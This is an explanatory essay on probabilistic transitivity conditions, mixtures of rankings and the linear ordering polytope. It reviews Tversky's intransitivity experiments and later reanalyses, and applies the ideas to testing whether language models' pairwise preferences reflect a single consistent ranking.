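In a story by Regenwetter and colleagues, Jim considers switching to another student's adviser. Bob's adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These majorities form a ranking, so they satisfy weak transitivity. But they violate the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. If Bob's adviser always chose the nearest place, he would choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least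 80% of the time, wherever he taught. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that he is the only adviser whose rationality is in doubt.

That conclusion depends on him never making errors. Suppose he always prefers the alumni centre to the library and the library to the coffee shop, but answers against this ranking 10% of the time for each of those pairs and 30% of the time when choosing between the alumni centre and the coffee shop. He would then produce the same figures with one fixed, transitive ranking. A violation of the triangle inequality rules out error-free mixtures of rankings, and a violation of weak transitivity rules out a single ranking with error rates below one half. Neither violation alone shows that the agent's preferences are cyclic.

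Weak transitivity and the triangle inequality are independent of each other, as two triples of p(x,y), p(y,z) and p(x,z) in *Do large language models rank moral values* show. The triple (1, 1, 1/2) satisfies weak transitivity but violates the triangle inequality, because an agent that always ranks x above y and y above z would have to choose x over z every time. The triple (0.6, 0.6, 0.4) satisfies the triangle inequality, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 is below the limit of 1, but it violates weak transitivity because the agent usually chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. The triangle inequality is stricter than weak transitivity only when p(x,y) and p(y,z) add up to more than 1.5.

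The next table lists the conditions that each account of varying choices guarantees.

| Source of the choices | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, with any error rate below one half in each pair | Yes | No | No | No |
| Equal-noise utility model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unequal-noise Thurstone model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mixture of rankings in general | No | No | No | Yes |

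"No" means only that the condition can fail. Some mixtures of very different rankings satisfy all four conditions, so passing them does not show that an agent has a single ranking.

### The linear ordering polytope

Geometry makes it easier to see how much each condition rules out. With three options, p(x,y), p(y,z) and p(z,x) can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a unit cube. At each of the eight corners, the model always makes the same choice from a given pair. Six corners are rankings and two are cycles.

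A mixture of rankings is a weighted average of the six ranking corners. All such averages form a flat-faced solid called the *linear ordering polytope*. This solid is the cube with its two cyclic corners cut off along the planes where the three coordinates add up to 1 and to 2. The two cuts correspond to the triangle inequalities, and each removes a sixth of the cube, leaving two thirds.

Weak transitivity instead removes a smaller cube, with sides of 1/2, at each of the two cyclic corners. Each smaller cube is an eighth of the total volume, so three quarters remains. The two conditions remove overlapping but different regions, and five eighths of the cube satisfies both.

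With five options there are ten pairs, so the cube has ten dimensions. Weak transitivity then allows about 12% of the possible sets of choice probabilities, because 120 of the 1,024 patterns of majorities are rankings and each pattern takes up an equal part of the cube. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated a million random points and estimated that the polytope occupies 5% of the cube and that 2.9% of the cube meets both conditions. So only about a quarter of the sets that satisfy weak transitivity could come from a mixture of rankings.

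The random preference model lets an agent's ranking vary freely, but with five options it still excludes 95% of the possible sets of choice probabilities. This small volume counters the complaint that mixtures allow almost any behavior. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden had described the model as "difficult to reject". These volumes count every set of probabilities equally, so they measure how demanding a condition is, not how likely a real agent is to meet it.

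For up to five options, the triangle inequalities fully describe the polytope, provided that each probability lies between 0 and 1 and that p(x,y) + p(y,x) = 1. Moderate transitivity implies the triangle inequality, so any moderately transitive choice probabilities for five or fewer options could come from a mixture of rankings.

This fails with six options, as He and Natenzon show with an example adapted from work by de Souza. In one version, an agent always chooses option 1 over 3 and 6, option 2 over 3 and 5, and option 4 over 5 and 6. In the other nine pairs, it chooses the lower-numbered option between 53% and 60% of the time. These probabilities satisfy moderate transitivity, and therefore every triangle inequality. But the agent chooses 3 over 4 about 53% of the time, 6 over 2 40% of the time, and 5 over 1 40% of the time, and no ranking consistent with its certain choices can include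 more than one of these three preferences. If 3 is above 4, then 2 must be above 6 and 1 above 5. If 6 is above 2 and 5 is above 1, the certain choices create a cycle in which 6 is above 2, 2 above 5, 5 above 1 and 1 above 6. In a mixture of rankings, the three probabilities could therefore total at most 1, but here they total about 1.33.

Ruling out such cases takes many more inequalities. A full description of the polytope, including the basic limits on each probability, has 910 inequalities for six options and 87,472 for seven. For eight options, *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) cites a lower bound of 488,602,996, although the polytope has only 40,320 corners. Peter Fishburn surveyed the problem in 1992, and a general solution still looks unlikely. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) lists several families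 of additional inequalities but does not try to classify them all, because they are so numerous and varied.

Researchers can avoid the inequalities by working with the corners directly. For seven options, *Do large language models rank moral values* uses a linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy linear constraints, to search for a weight for each of the 5,040 rankings. No weight may be negative, the weights must add up to 1, and for each of the 21 pairs, the total weight of the rankings that put x above y must equal p(x,y). A mixture of rankings can produce the choice probabilities if and only if such weights exist.

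This approach also becomes impractical as the number of options grows, since ten options have 3,628,800 rankings. Davis-Stober and colleagues reduce the work by representing rankings as paths through a network. In one such network, each path starts from an empty list and adds one option at a time. For ten options, this network has only 5,120 links, because many rankings share steps.

Even this would be infeasible for the 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used, because the number of possible rankings has 1,135 digits. Researchers can still test small subsets of the outcomes. If the choice probabilities for any subset cannot come from a mixture of rankings, then neither can those for the whole list. Passing the test on every subset of five would not guarantee that the whole list passes, because the first violation might appear only in a subset of six.

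## What choice probabilities cannot distinguish

Suppose a language model chooses x over y, y over z and x over z, each 80% of the time. These choice probabilities satisfy all four transitivity conditions, but very different agents could produce them. One agent has a single ranking and makes occasional mistakes. Another switches between a ranking and its reverse. A third has cyclic preferences 40% of the time.

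### One noisy scale or many exact rankings

Since every Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model is also a mixture of rankings, one noisy scale and many exact rankings can predict identical choices. Take a Bradley–Terry agent that chooses the kayak over the horse at odds of 9 to 1 and the horse over ten dollars at odds of 4 to 1. If we add noise to all three utilities at once and sort the results, the six possible rankings come up with these probabilities (the noise in this model follows a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution):

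| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| kayak, horse, ten dollars | 70.2% |
| kayak, ten dollars, horse | 17.6% |
| horse, kayak, ten dollars | 9.5% |
| ten dollars, kayak, horse | 2.2% |
| horse, ten dollars, kayak | 0.3% |
| ten dollars, horse, kayak | 0.2% |

Another agent could have no noise and no fixed utilities. At each choice, it draws one of these six rankings, with these probabilities, and follows it exactly. It chooses the kayak over the horse 90% of the time (70.2 + 17.6 + 2.2), just as the Bradley–Terry agent does, and the two agents also have the same choice probabilities for the other pairs. Pairwise choices therefore cannot distinguish the two agents, however many we collect.

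The Bradley–Terry model is a simpler account of these choices than a mixture of rankings. It uses two utility differences, while a mixture of six rankings has five adjustable weights. It also predicts the third choice probability from the other two, and that prediction could have failed. This is a good reason to use the model to summarise the data, but it is weaker evidence that the agent has a single scale of values, since the mixture in the table makes the same successful prediction.

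Choices that violate strong transitivity can be just as ambiguous. *Is Complexity the Problem?* discusses an experiment by John Clithero in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Perhaps everyone has similar tastes but finds chocolate hard to compare with fruit. But the same figures would come from a population in which nobody ever wavers:

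- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks.
- 23% rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16% rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

With a single language model, the shares would be shares of occasions instead of people.

### An agent that sometimes reverses its ranking

Suppose a model ranks x above y above z, but misreads one question in five as asking which option is worse. It then answers those questions as if its ranking were reversed, so it chooses the higher-ranked option in every pair with probability 0.8. Its majority choices contain no cycles, and a utility model with the same ranking predicts all of them correctly.

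The Bradley–Terry model does not fit these figures, because odds of 4 to 1 for each neighbouring pair imply odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, for x against z. The maximum-likelihood fit predicts about 73% for the two neighbouring pairs and 87% for x against z. A researcher with the output probabilities would see the mismatch at once, but one testing sampled answers on these three options alone would need about 75 answers per pair to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, suggest that low accuracy in predicting new votes may be a sign of several types of voter. This example shows that high accuracy is not a sign that there is only one type.

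The unequal-noise Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues fitted, can match the same figures almost perfectly. Give x a standard deviation of 1, and y and z standard deviations of 0.01. Let the means be 0.8535 for x, 0.0119 for y and 0 for z. Then

p(x,y) = Φ(0.8416 / 1.00005) ≈ 0.800

p(y,z) = Φ(0.0119 / 0.01414) ≈ 0.800

p(x,z) = Φ(0.8535 / 1.00005) ≈ 0.803

The values of y and z hardly vary, so a tiny gap between their means is enough for y to be chosen over z 80% of the time. That gap has almost no effect on how often either is chosen over x, whose value varies a hundred times as much.

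The same method works for longer lists if each option's standard deviation is much smaller than that of the option ranked just above it. With ten options, each with a tenth of the standard deviation of the one above, every choice probability can lie between 80% and 83%. But the largest standard deviation is then a billion times the smallest, and for 500 options the ratio would be too large for a computer's standard number format. A practical fitting procedure might not reach such extreme values. If each standard deviation had to be at least half the one above it, a model that matched the 80% for neighbouring options would predict up to about 97% for distant ones. So if a fitted model predicted the percentages in a long list well, that would be some evidence that the agent does not reverse its whole ranking. High held-out accuracy would not be evidence of this, because it ignores the percentages.

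If an agent follows one ranking more than half the time, that ranking determines all its majority choices. A utility model can therefore predict every majority correctly, even if the agent follows different rankings or has cyclic preferences 49% of the time.

### Cycles that cancel out

Suppose an agent's preferences are never transitive. Half the time it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The other half, it has the opposite preference in every pair. Each choice probability is then 0.5, so the agent appears indifferent and satisfies all four conditions.

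The two cycles need not be equally common for the agent's choice probabilities to satisfy the triangle inequality, as long as neither occurs on more than two thirds of occasions. The cycles are opposite corners of the cube of choice probabilities for three options, and the middle third of the diagonal between them lies inside the linear ordering polytope. When one cycle occurs on exactly two thirds of occasions, the agent's choice probabilities are the same as those of Jim's adviser, who had a transitive ranking every day.

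In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) uses a similar comparison to criticise tests based on the triangle inequality. One hypothetical person answers all three questions in each of 100 rounds, and the answers form one cycle in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in the other 34. A second person's answers follow three transitive rankings, in 33, 33 and 34 rounds. Their choice proportions differ by at most one percentage point, although the first person's answers are cyclic in every round and the second person's are always transitive.

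An agent can also have cyclic preferences on some occasions even when it has a clear majority choice in every pair. An equal mixture of a ranking and its reverse gives 0.5 for every pair, and so does an equal mixture of a cycle and its reverse, so we can exchange one mixture for the other without changing any choice probability. The agent that follows xyz on 80% of occasions and zyx on 20% has choice probabilities of 0.8. If we replace 20 percentage points of each ranking with 20 points of each cycle, the new agent follows xyz on 60% of occasions and has cyclic preferences on the other 40%, but all its choice probabilities are still 0.8.

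More decisive choices leave fewer occasions on which preferences can be cyclic. An agent that prefers x to y and y to z has a cycle only when it also prefers z to x, and the reverse cycle requires it to prefer y to x. If the agent chooses x over y, y over z, and x over z with probability 0.99 each, each cycle can occur on at most 1% of occasions.

### Different mixtures with the same choice probabilities

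Even if we know that an agent always follows a transitive ranking, its choices between pairs may not reveal which rankings it uses. Suppose an agent follows xyz 60% of the time, each of xzy, yxz, yzx and zxy 10% of the time, and never zyx. It chooses x over y, y over z, and x over z with probability 0.8 each, the same as the agent that followed zyx a fifth of the time.

Three options give three pairwise choice probabilities, but a mixture of the six possible rankings has five free weights. With five options there are ten choice probabilities and 119 free weights, and with ten options there are 45 choice probabilities and more than 3.6 million free weights. The data can therefore show that some mixture of rankings fits, but many different mixtures will fit equally well.

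Researchers can narrow the possibilities by assuming more about the rankings, for example that the agent switches between two sets of utilities, each with Bradley–Terry noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for almost all possible values, exact choice probabilities for at least five options then determine both sets of utilities and how often the agent uses each. Five options give ten choice probabilities for nine unknowns (four utility differences in each set and one frequency), while four options give only six probabilities for seven unknowns.

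The words "almost all" allow for exceptions, such as an agent that uses one set of utilities half the time and its negative the other half. Every choice probability is then 0.5, however strong the opposed preferences are. Mixtures close to an exception may also be hard to recover from a limited number of answers. The proof covers only two sets of utilities, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that many related questions remain open. Chawla and colleagues fit a more complex mixture to language models. They call it "liable to be unidentifiable" and check their method on synthetic data with a known right answer.

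### What decisive choices do show

Suppose an agent always follows some ranking, and chooses x over y and y over z at least 90% of the time each. It can rank y above x on at most 10% of occasions, and z above y on at most 10%. On at least 80% of occasions, therefore, it ranks x above y above z. The same reasoning applies to a ranking of n options. If the agent chooses each neighbouring pair in that order at least 90% of the time, the share of occasions on which it follows the whole ranking is at least

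1 − 0.1(n − 1)

If an agent follows some ranking on each occasion, and its choice between each neighbouring pair of options matches its majority ranking 90% of the time, then it must follow that whole ranking at least 80% of the time with three options and 60% with five. With eleven or more, it might never follow it. For example, an agent with eleven options might have ten rankings, each of which swaps a different neighbouring pair in the majority ranking, and follow each on 10% of occasions. It would choose between neighbouring options in the majority order 90% of the time and between all other pairs in that order every time, but it would never follow the majority ranking itself. The difference hardly matters in this example, because all ten rankings are nearly the same as the majority ranking.

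Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes. A model is guaranteed to follow its full ranking of them at least half the time only if it orders each neighbouring pair correctly about 99.9% of the time. Neighbours in such a long list are often nearly tied. Twenty answers per pair would also be far too few to establish that rate, because even if all twenty agreed, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

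Researchers can learn more from a few widely spaced outcomes. Suppose a model's choices put five outcomes in order, from a cure for cancer down to an asteroid strike, and it chooses each neighbouring pair in that order 99% of the time. If it always follows some ranking, it must put all five in that order on at least 96% of occasions. If we don't assume its preferences are transitive, we must allow for a reversal in any of the ten pairs. If it chooses each of the ten in that order 99% of the time, all ten must still match the order on at least 90% of occasions. Such data would be good evidence that the model consistently ranks great benefits above disasters, but little evidence about finer comparisons.

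Decisive choices are also poor evidence about the sizes of utilities. If the asteroid loses every comparison, lowering its utility always improves the fit of a Bradley–Terry model, so no finite value fits best. Researchers can get a finite value by adding a penalty for extreme utilities, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* explains, but the gap between the asteroid's utility and those of the other outcomes then depends partly on the size of the penalty.

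### Several choices in one context

When researchers sample a language model's answers to separate prompts, each draw is independent, so even a million answers show only the choice probabilities for each prompt. Several choices within one context could show more if the model keeps the same ranking throughout. The agents in this table all have choice probabilities of 0.8, but they would give different combinations of answers to the three questions.

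| Agent | All three choices fit xyz | All three fit zyx | The choices form a cycle | They fit another ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ranks xyz, with independent errors in 20% of choices | 51.2% | 0.8% | 16% | 32% |
| Follows xyz 80% of the time and zyx 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Follows xyz 60% of the time and four other rankings 10% each | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Follows xyz 60% of the time and two opposed cycles 20% each | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

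Combinations of answers are much harder to study when there are many options. For five options, Regenwetter and colleagues count 1,023 free parameters in the distribution of complete answer patterns, compared with ten if all the choices are independent. Language models pose another difficulty, because earlier answers in a context can influence later ones. A model might give consistent answers because it follows one ranking, or because it adjusts each answer to fit the earlier ones. Researchers could check for such adjustment by changing the order of the questions, or by inserting an earlier answer that the model did not give.

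### Choices from larger sets

Asking for the best of three options can also separate agents that have the same choice probabilities on pairs. The agent that switches between xyz and zyx would pick x 80% of the time, z 20% and y never. The agent with five rankings would pick x 70% of the time, y 20% and z 10%. The unequal-noise Thurstone model that matched them on pairs would predict about 80% for x, 16% for y and 4% for z.

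With three options, the choice probabilities from every pair and from the full set are enough to determine a mixture of rankings, but with four or more they may not be. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, analyses a counterexample by Peter Fishburn. We can illustrate it with an agent that always ranks a holiday in Paris or Rome above a kayak or a horse. Half the time it prefers Paris to Rome, and half the time it prefers the kayak to the horse. It might prefer the kayak whenever it prefers Paris, or it might prefer the horse whenever it prefers Paris. Its choice probabilities would be the same either way, even if we offered every possible set of the four options, because it chooses the kayak or the horse only when no holiday is available, so no single choice reveals both preferences.

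The psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1978 that choice probabilities from every set of options determine, for any option, the probability that a particular group of other options ranks above it and all the rest rank below. They do not determine how the order within the higher group relates to the order within the lower one. Turansick proved that a mixture of rankings is ambiguous, meaning that a different mixture gives the same choice probabilities, exactly when it includes two rankings that share the same top group but differ in their order both within that group and below it. The Bradley–Terry model, in its standard extension to larger sets, gives every ranking some probability, so its mixture is always ambiguous when there are four or more options.

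A researcher could avoid the ambiguity by ruling out some rankings in advance, but this often means ruling out most of them. Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, show that even with choices from every set of options, a researcher can allow at most 50 of the 120 rankings of five options and still guarantee a unique answer. For nine options, the limit is 1,794 out of 362,880. The restriction may still be reasonable if independent evidence supports it. If Jim knows that his adviser has only three rankings, one for each building, he can work out how often she follows each one. For example, she picks the library over the alumni centre only on Wednesdays, so the frequency of that choice is the share of Wednesdays.

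The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to full rankings. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), full rankings of four options are enough to identify a mixture of two Plackett–Luce models.

Lotteries can help too, because one choice can involve several preferences at once. Suppose the agent with the holidays and gifts prefers one city to the other by as much as it prefers one gift to the other, and must choose between two lotteries. The first gives an even chance of Paris or the kayak, and the second gives a 51% chance of Rome and a 49% chance of the horse. If the agent prefers the kayak exactly when it prefers Paris, it will choose each lottery half the time. If it prefers the kayak exactly when it prefers Rome, the two preferences cancel out, and it will always choose the second lottery for the slightly higher chance of a holiday.

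*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) shows that if an agent maximises expected utility on every occasion, its choices among lotteries determine the full distribution of its preferences. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that this can fail for agents that do not maximise expected utility, though data on combinations of choices may again help. The method therefore depends on an assumption about how the agent treats risk, which researchers would need to test separately for a language model.

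### Changes with a known cause

Jim could learn still more by recording the day of each meeting. His adviser's choices vary when he pools them, but her ranking depends only on the weekday. Researchers can similarly change the wording, the language or the role a language model is playing, and check which choices change together. Suppose a researcher pools choices from five wordings and finds that a model chooses x over y, y over z and x over z 80% of the time each. If the model always follows the ranking xyz with four of the wordings and zyx with the fifth, the researcher has found both the mixture and its cause. If every pair stays at 80% within each wording, the wording does not explain the variation, and the model could still be any of the agents in the table.

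## Repeated-choice experiments with people

Between 1953 and 1962, at least seven studies tested whether people's choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and none found a significant violation. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) argued that researchers were unlikely to find one without a theory of where to look. He asked whether he could reliably produce intransitive choices, and under what conditions, rather than whether human preferences are transitive in general.

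His theory was that people simplify hard comparisons by ignoring small differences. For example, an employer might care most about intelligence but distrust small gaps in IQ scores. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, she picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise she picks the more experienced one. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Ben has 122 and four years, and Cal has 124 and two years. The employer chooses Ann over Ben and Ben over Cal, because each pair differs by only two points. But she chooses Cal over Ann, because their scores differ by four. Such a rule is called a *lexicographic semiorder*.

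### Five gambles

To test the idea, Tversky used gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The black part grew by only 15 degrees from each gamble to the next. He expected some people to ignore this small difference and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in the chance of winning is four times as large between a and e, so the same people should notice it and choose e.

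Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a pre-test on the four neighbouring pairs and the pair a and e. Tversky invited back the eight who mostly followed the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times, with irrelevant gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier choices. They had to choose even when they were indifferent.

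One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight participants violated weak transitivity, always in the predicted direction. By Tversky's calculations, five of these violations were significant at the 5% level. Another participant explained afterwards that he took the higher prize when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

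As the theory predicts, fewer students showed the pre-test pattern when Tversky doubled the gaps in the odds. Among 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original gambles and six with the wider gaps.

Tversky defined preferring x to y as choosing x more than half the time. Under this definition, transitivity becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which he called "the most general probabilistic version of transitivity". He held that inconsistency alone could not explain a violation. This overlooks people like Jim's adviser, whose ranking is transitive every day but changes from day to day.

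Tversky also doubted that his participants were necessarily irrational. A shortcut can work well for everyday choices and still fail on gambles that an experimenter designed to exploit its weaknesses.

### Counting cycles

In a second experiment, Tversky asked students to choose between college applicants. He had only three answers per pair, which was too few for his significance test, so he counted cycles instead. Among the 15 students he had selected, 30.7% of the triads were cyclic, compared with the 19.9% he expected under weak transitivity. Many later researchers used simpler counts to measure how intransitive a person or group was, much as Mazeika and colleagues did with language models.

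Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the trouble with such counts by comparing two sets of preferences over objects numbered from 0 to 101. Suppose two people hold these preferences, and each prefers the higher number in every pair but one. The first person prefers 0 to 2, which creates one cycle because 2 beats 1, 1 beats 0, and 0 beats 2. The second person prefers 0 to 101, which creates a cycle through every number in between. For example, 101 beats 50, 50 beats 0, and 0 beats 101. Each person is a single reversal away from a perfect ranking, but the first has one cycle and the second has 100.

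The total mixes up the number of reversals with their size, so a hundred cycles could come from one large reversal or from a hundred small ones. It may still seem fair to count the second reversal as worse, since 0 and 101 are so far apart.

There is also a limit on how many triads can be cyclic. For an odd number of options k, the largest possible share is

(k + 1) / (4(k − 2))

The largest possible share of cyclic triples is one half with five options, but it falls towards one quarter, the rate that coin tosses would produce, as the list grows. For 500 options, the number Mazeika and colleagues used, the limit is about 25.2%. A cycle rate near 25% on such a list could come from random answers or from preferences that are as intransitive as possible. A rate of 2% rules out both, but it doesn't show how many pairs depart from the nearest ranking. Tversky, following earlier work by H. William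 Morrison, recommended asking about a few well-chosen options many times instead of many options a few times.

### A hypothesis with edges

Tversky used a likelihood-ratio test for his main experiment. The test compares how probable the answers are under the observed proportions with how probable they are under the best-fitting proportions that satisfy the hypothesis. Twice the logarithm of this ratio measures the misfit. Researchers usually compare the result with a chi-square distribution to see how often chance would produce a misfit at least as large.

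That works if the hypothesis fixes a probability at an exact value, such as 1/2. Weak transitivity constrains only which side of 1/2 the probabilities are on, so the values it allows form a region with edges. When the observed proportions fall outside the region, the best-fitting point within it lies on an edge, where the usual distribution no longer applies.

Suppose the hypothesis is that p(x,y) is at least 1/2, and the true value is exactly 1/2. About half of samples will fit the hypothesis perfectly, so only the other half can count against it. The usual cut-off of 3.84 then gives false alarms 2.5% of the time instead of 5%, and the cut-off that gives 5% is 2.71. With several requirements, the correct distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-squares, and the weights depend on the shape of the region near the best-fitting point. Tests that allow for this are called order-constrained.

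Weak transitivity is especially awkward to test because its region consists of many blocks, one for each ranking, and the nearest block may not be the obvious one. For the participant who chose a over e 15% of the time, Tversky reported a misfit of 11.82, which is the misfit for the ranking abcde. The ranking bcdea has a smaller misfit, 9.33, although both rankings require moving three of the observed proportions to one half.

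Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, reanalysed Tversky's data with a valid test and found that only one of the eight participants significantly violated weak transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. They also counted 110 studies after 1985 that still reported that Tversky had shown violations of transitivity or of rational choice in general.

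But the corrected test was conservative. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) applied more accurate methods and found significant violations for three of the eight. That is fewer than Tversky's five but too many to attribute to chance, since eight tests at the 5% level would produce three or more false positives less than 1% of the time.

### Testing the triangle inequality instead

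Regenwetter and colleagues objected to weak transitivity itself, because people like Jim's adviser can fail it. They tested the triangle inequality instead. With five options, choice rates satisfy that inequality exactly when a mixture of rankings could produce them.

Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one of the 20 triangle inequalities that apply to five options. Only one did so significantly (p = 0.01), though another was borderline (p = 0.05). The participant who chose a over e 15% of the time violated six, but the sums exceeded their limit of 1 by at most 0.15 (p = 0.34). Another participant violated only one inequality but had a lower p-value (0.20), so counting violated inequalities can mislead in the same way as counting cycles.

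Regenwetter and colleagues also criticise the pre-test, which selected people who seemed prone to intransitivity. If none of the ten rejected volunteers would have violated the inequalities, one significant result among 18 people is about what chance would produce. Tversky had argued that selecting participants was irrelevant to whether a given person was intransitive, and he was right, because the pre-test and the main experiment used separate answers. But even with eight people, testing each at the 5% level can produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

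Regenwetter and colleagues then reanalysed data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Most of these data were totals for groups. Of 107 such data sets, 12 violated the inequalities, four of them significantly. A 5% test could produce about five significant violations by chance. Group totals are also weak evidence about individuals, because one person's cycle can cancel out another's.

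Only two of the earlier studies collected many answers from each individual without selecting participants for intransitivity. There were no significant violations in the first, which tested five people, and four in the second, which tested 12 grey jays. If every jay had followed a mixture of rankings, four or more false alarms would occur in only about two of every thousand such experiments. The jays are therefore an exception to Regenwetter and colleagues' overall conclusion that violations occur no more often than the test's error rate.

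### A replication without selection

Regenwetter and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 18 University of Illinois students, whom they did not screen beforehand. The first set of gambles was Tversky's, with prizes adjusted to 2007 dollars. In the second set, every gamble had average winnings of $8.80, which made the choices harder. The prizes in the third set were gift certificates for things like 15 sandwiches or 40 film rentals. Each student chose from every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between, and played one of their chosen gambles for real at the end.

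The last column of this table comes from a companion paper, in which Regenwetter and colleagues tested weak transitivity on the same answers.

| Gambles | People violating a triangle inequality | Violating it significantly | Violating weak transitivity significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, with new prizes | 4 of 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal average winnings | 8 of 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Gift certificates | 6 of 18 | 0 | 0 |

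Respondent 16 is probably a real exception to the mixture model. The 54 tests of the triangle inequality found two significant violations, which is fewer than a 5% error rate could produce, but both came from this student, with p-values below 0.01. If all 18 students had followed mixtures of rankings, the chance that any of them would violate the inequality at that level on two of the three sets would be about one in 200.

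Respondent 16 could still have transitive preferences. On Tversky's gambles, this student's majority choices formed a perfect ranking, so a single ranking with errors could explain them. On the second set, the violation of weak transitivity was not significant. The three data sets that significantly violated weak transitivity were all compatible with mixtures of rankings. Each of the 54 data sets therefore fits a single ranking with errors, a mixture of rankings, or both.

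The experiment also shows that cycle counts can mislead. Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each student's answers into 20 rounds of ten choices, which gives 200 triads for each set of gambles. The two data sets in which Respondent 16 significantly violated the triangle inequality had 29 and 46 cycles. Twelve other data sets had more than 29 cycles, including one with 55, but none of them violated the inequality significantly and six satisfied it perfectly. Choosing by coin toss would produce 50 cycles on average, so a high count may only mean that a student was nearly indifferent.

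To check that their test could detect violations, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the region that mixtures allow. With 20 answers per pair, the test rejected 76.6% of them. None of the simulated data sets satisfied all the inequalities, but 36 of the 54 real ones did, according to the table (the paper's text gives 23). This is good evidence that the students' choices were not arbitrary, but weaker evidence against the pattern that Tversky predicted, because most of the simulated agents were probably much further outside the region than a person who occasionally ignores small differences in odds would be.

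Researchers have since used the same test to separate unstable preferences from intransitive ones. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, people with damage to part of the frontal lobes chose 15 times between the items in each pair. Their choices were unstable but compatible with a mixture of rankings.

Reviews disagree about whether anyone has replicated Tversky's result. *Risky decision making* lists several failures, including this experiment and Birnbaum and Gutierrez's *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007). Ranyard and colleagues list several successes. The reviews disagree partly because they use different criteria for a replication. Ranyard and colleagues refer to choice proportions that violate weak transitivity, which turn up repeatedly. The critics require choices that could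 not be explained by errors or by changes in people's rankings.

### Comparing models person by person

A significance test can reject a transitive model but cannot measure support for it, whereas a Bayes factor can be used for both. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another. These studies usually compare the transitive model with an unconstrained model in which every set of choice probabilities is equally likely before the data are considered.

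For five options, weak transitivity allows 11.7% of the possible sets of choice probabilities. If a person's answers raise the probability that the true set is among these from 11.7% to nearly 100%, the Bayes factor is about 1/0.117, or 8.5, which is the maximum for weak transitivity. Mixtures of rankings allow only about 5% of the possible sets, so their Bayes factor can reach about 20. A stricter model therefore gets more support when it fits. By a common convention, a Bayes factor above 3.2 is strong evidence for a model, and one below 0.32 is strong evidence against it.

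Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, used this approach to compare the main transitive and intransitive models for each person in seven earlier experiments and a new one with time pressure. Most people were transitive, but different transitive models fitted different people, so a researcher who applies only one test may misjudge some of them. The best type of model for each person stayed largely the same across conditions.

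Brown and colleagues report individual results for 30 people who chose among similar gambles in a brain-imaging study. Weak transitivity was the best model for eight people, and a mixture of rankings was best for six. A model that allows intransitive preferences was best for seven, and the evidence for the other nine was not strong enough to choose a model. The original researchers had classified 18 of the 30 as intransitive, using an index of intransitivity.

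The best-fitting model is not always a good guide to whether a person is transitive. For one of the seven people, there was also strong evidence for a mixture of rankings, with a Bayes factor of 14.8. Conversely, there was strong evidence against both transitive models for two of the nine undecided cases, and for eight of the 30 people altogether. Across Tversky's experiment and four replications, Ranyard and colleagues report strong evidence against weak transitivity for more than 20% of people, and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. So even if most people are transitive, a sizeable minority seems to make choices that neither transitive model explains well.

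### Two explanations of the same choices

A person with intransitive preferences can still pass the triangle-inequality test, because opposite cycles can cancel out. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but they prefer the transitive model because it is simple and makes risky predictions that mostly succeed.

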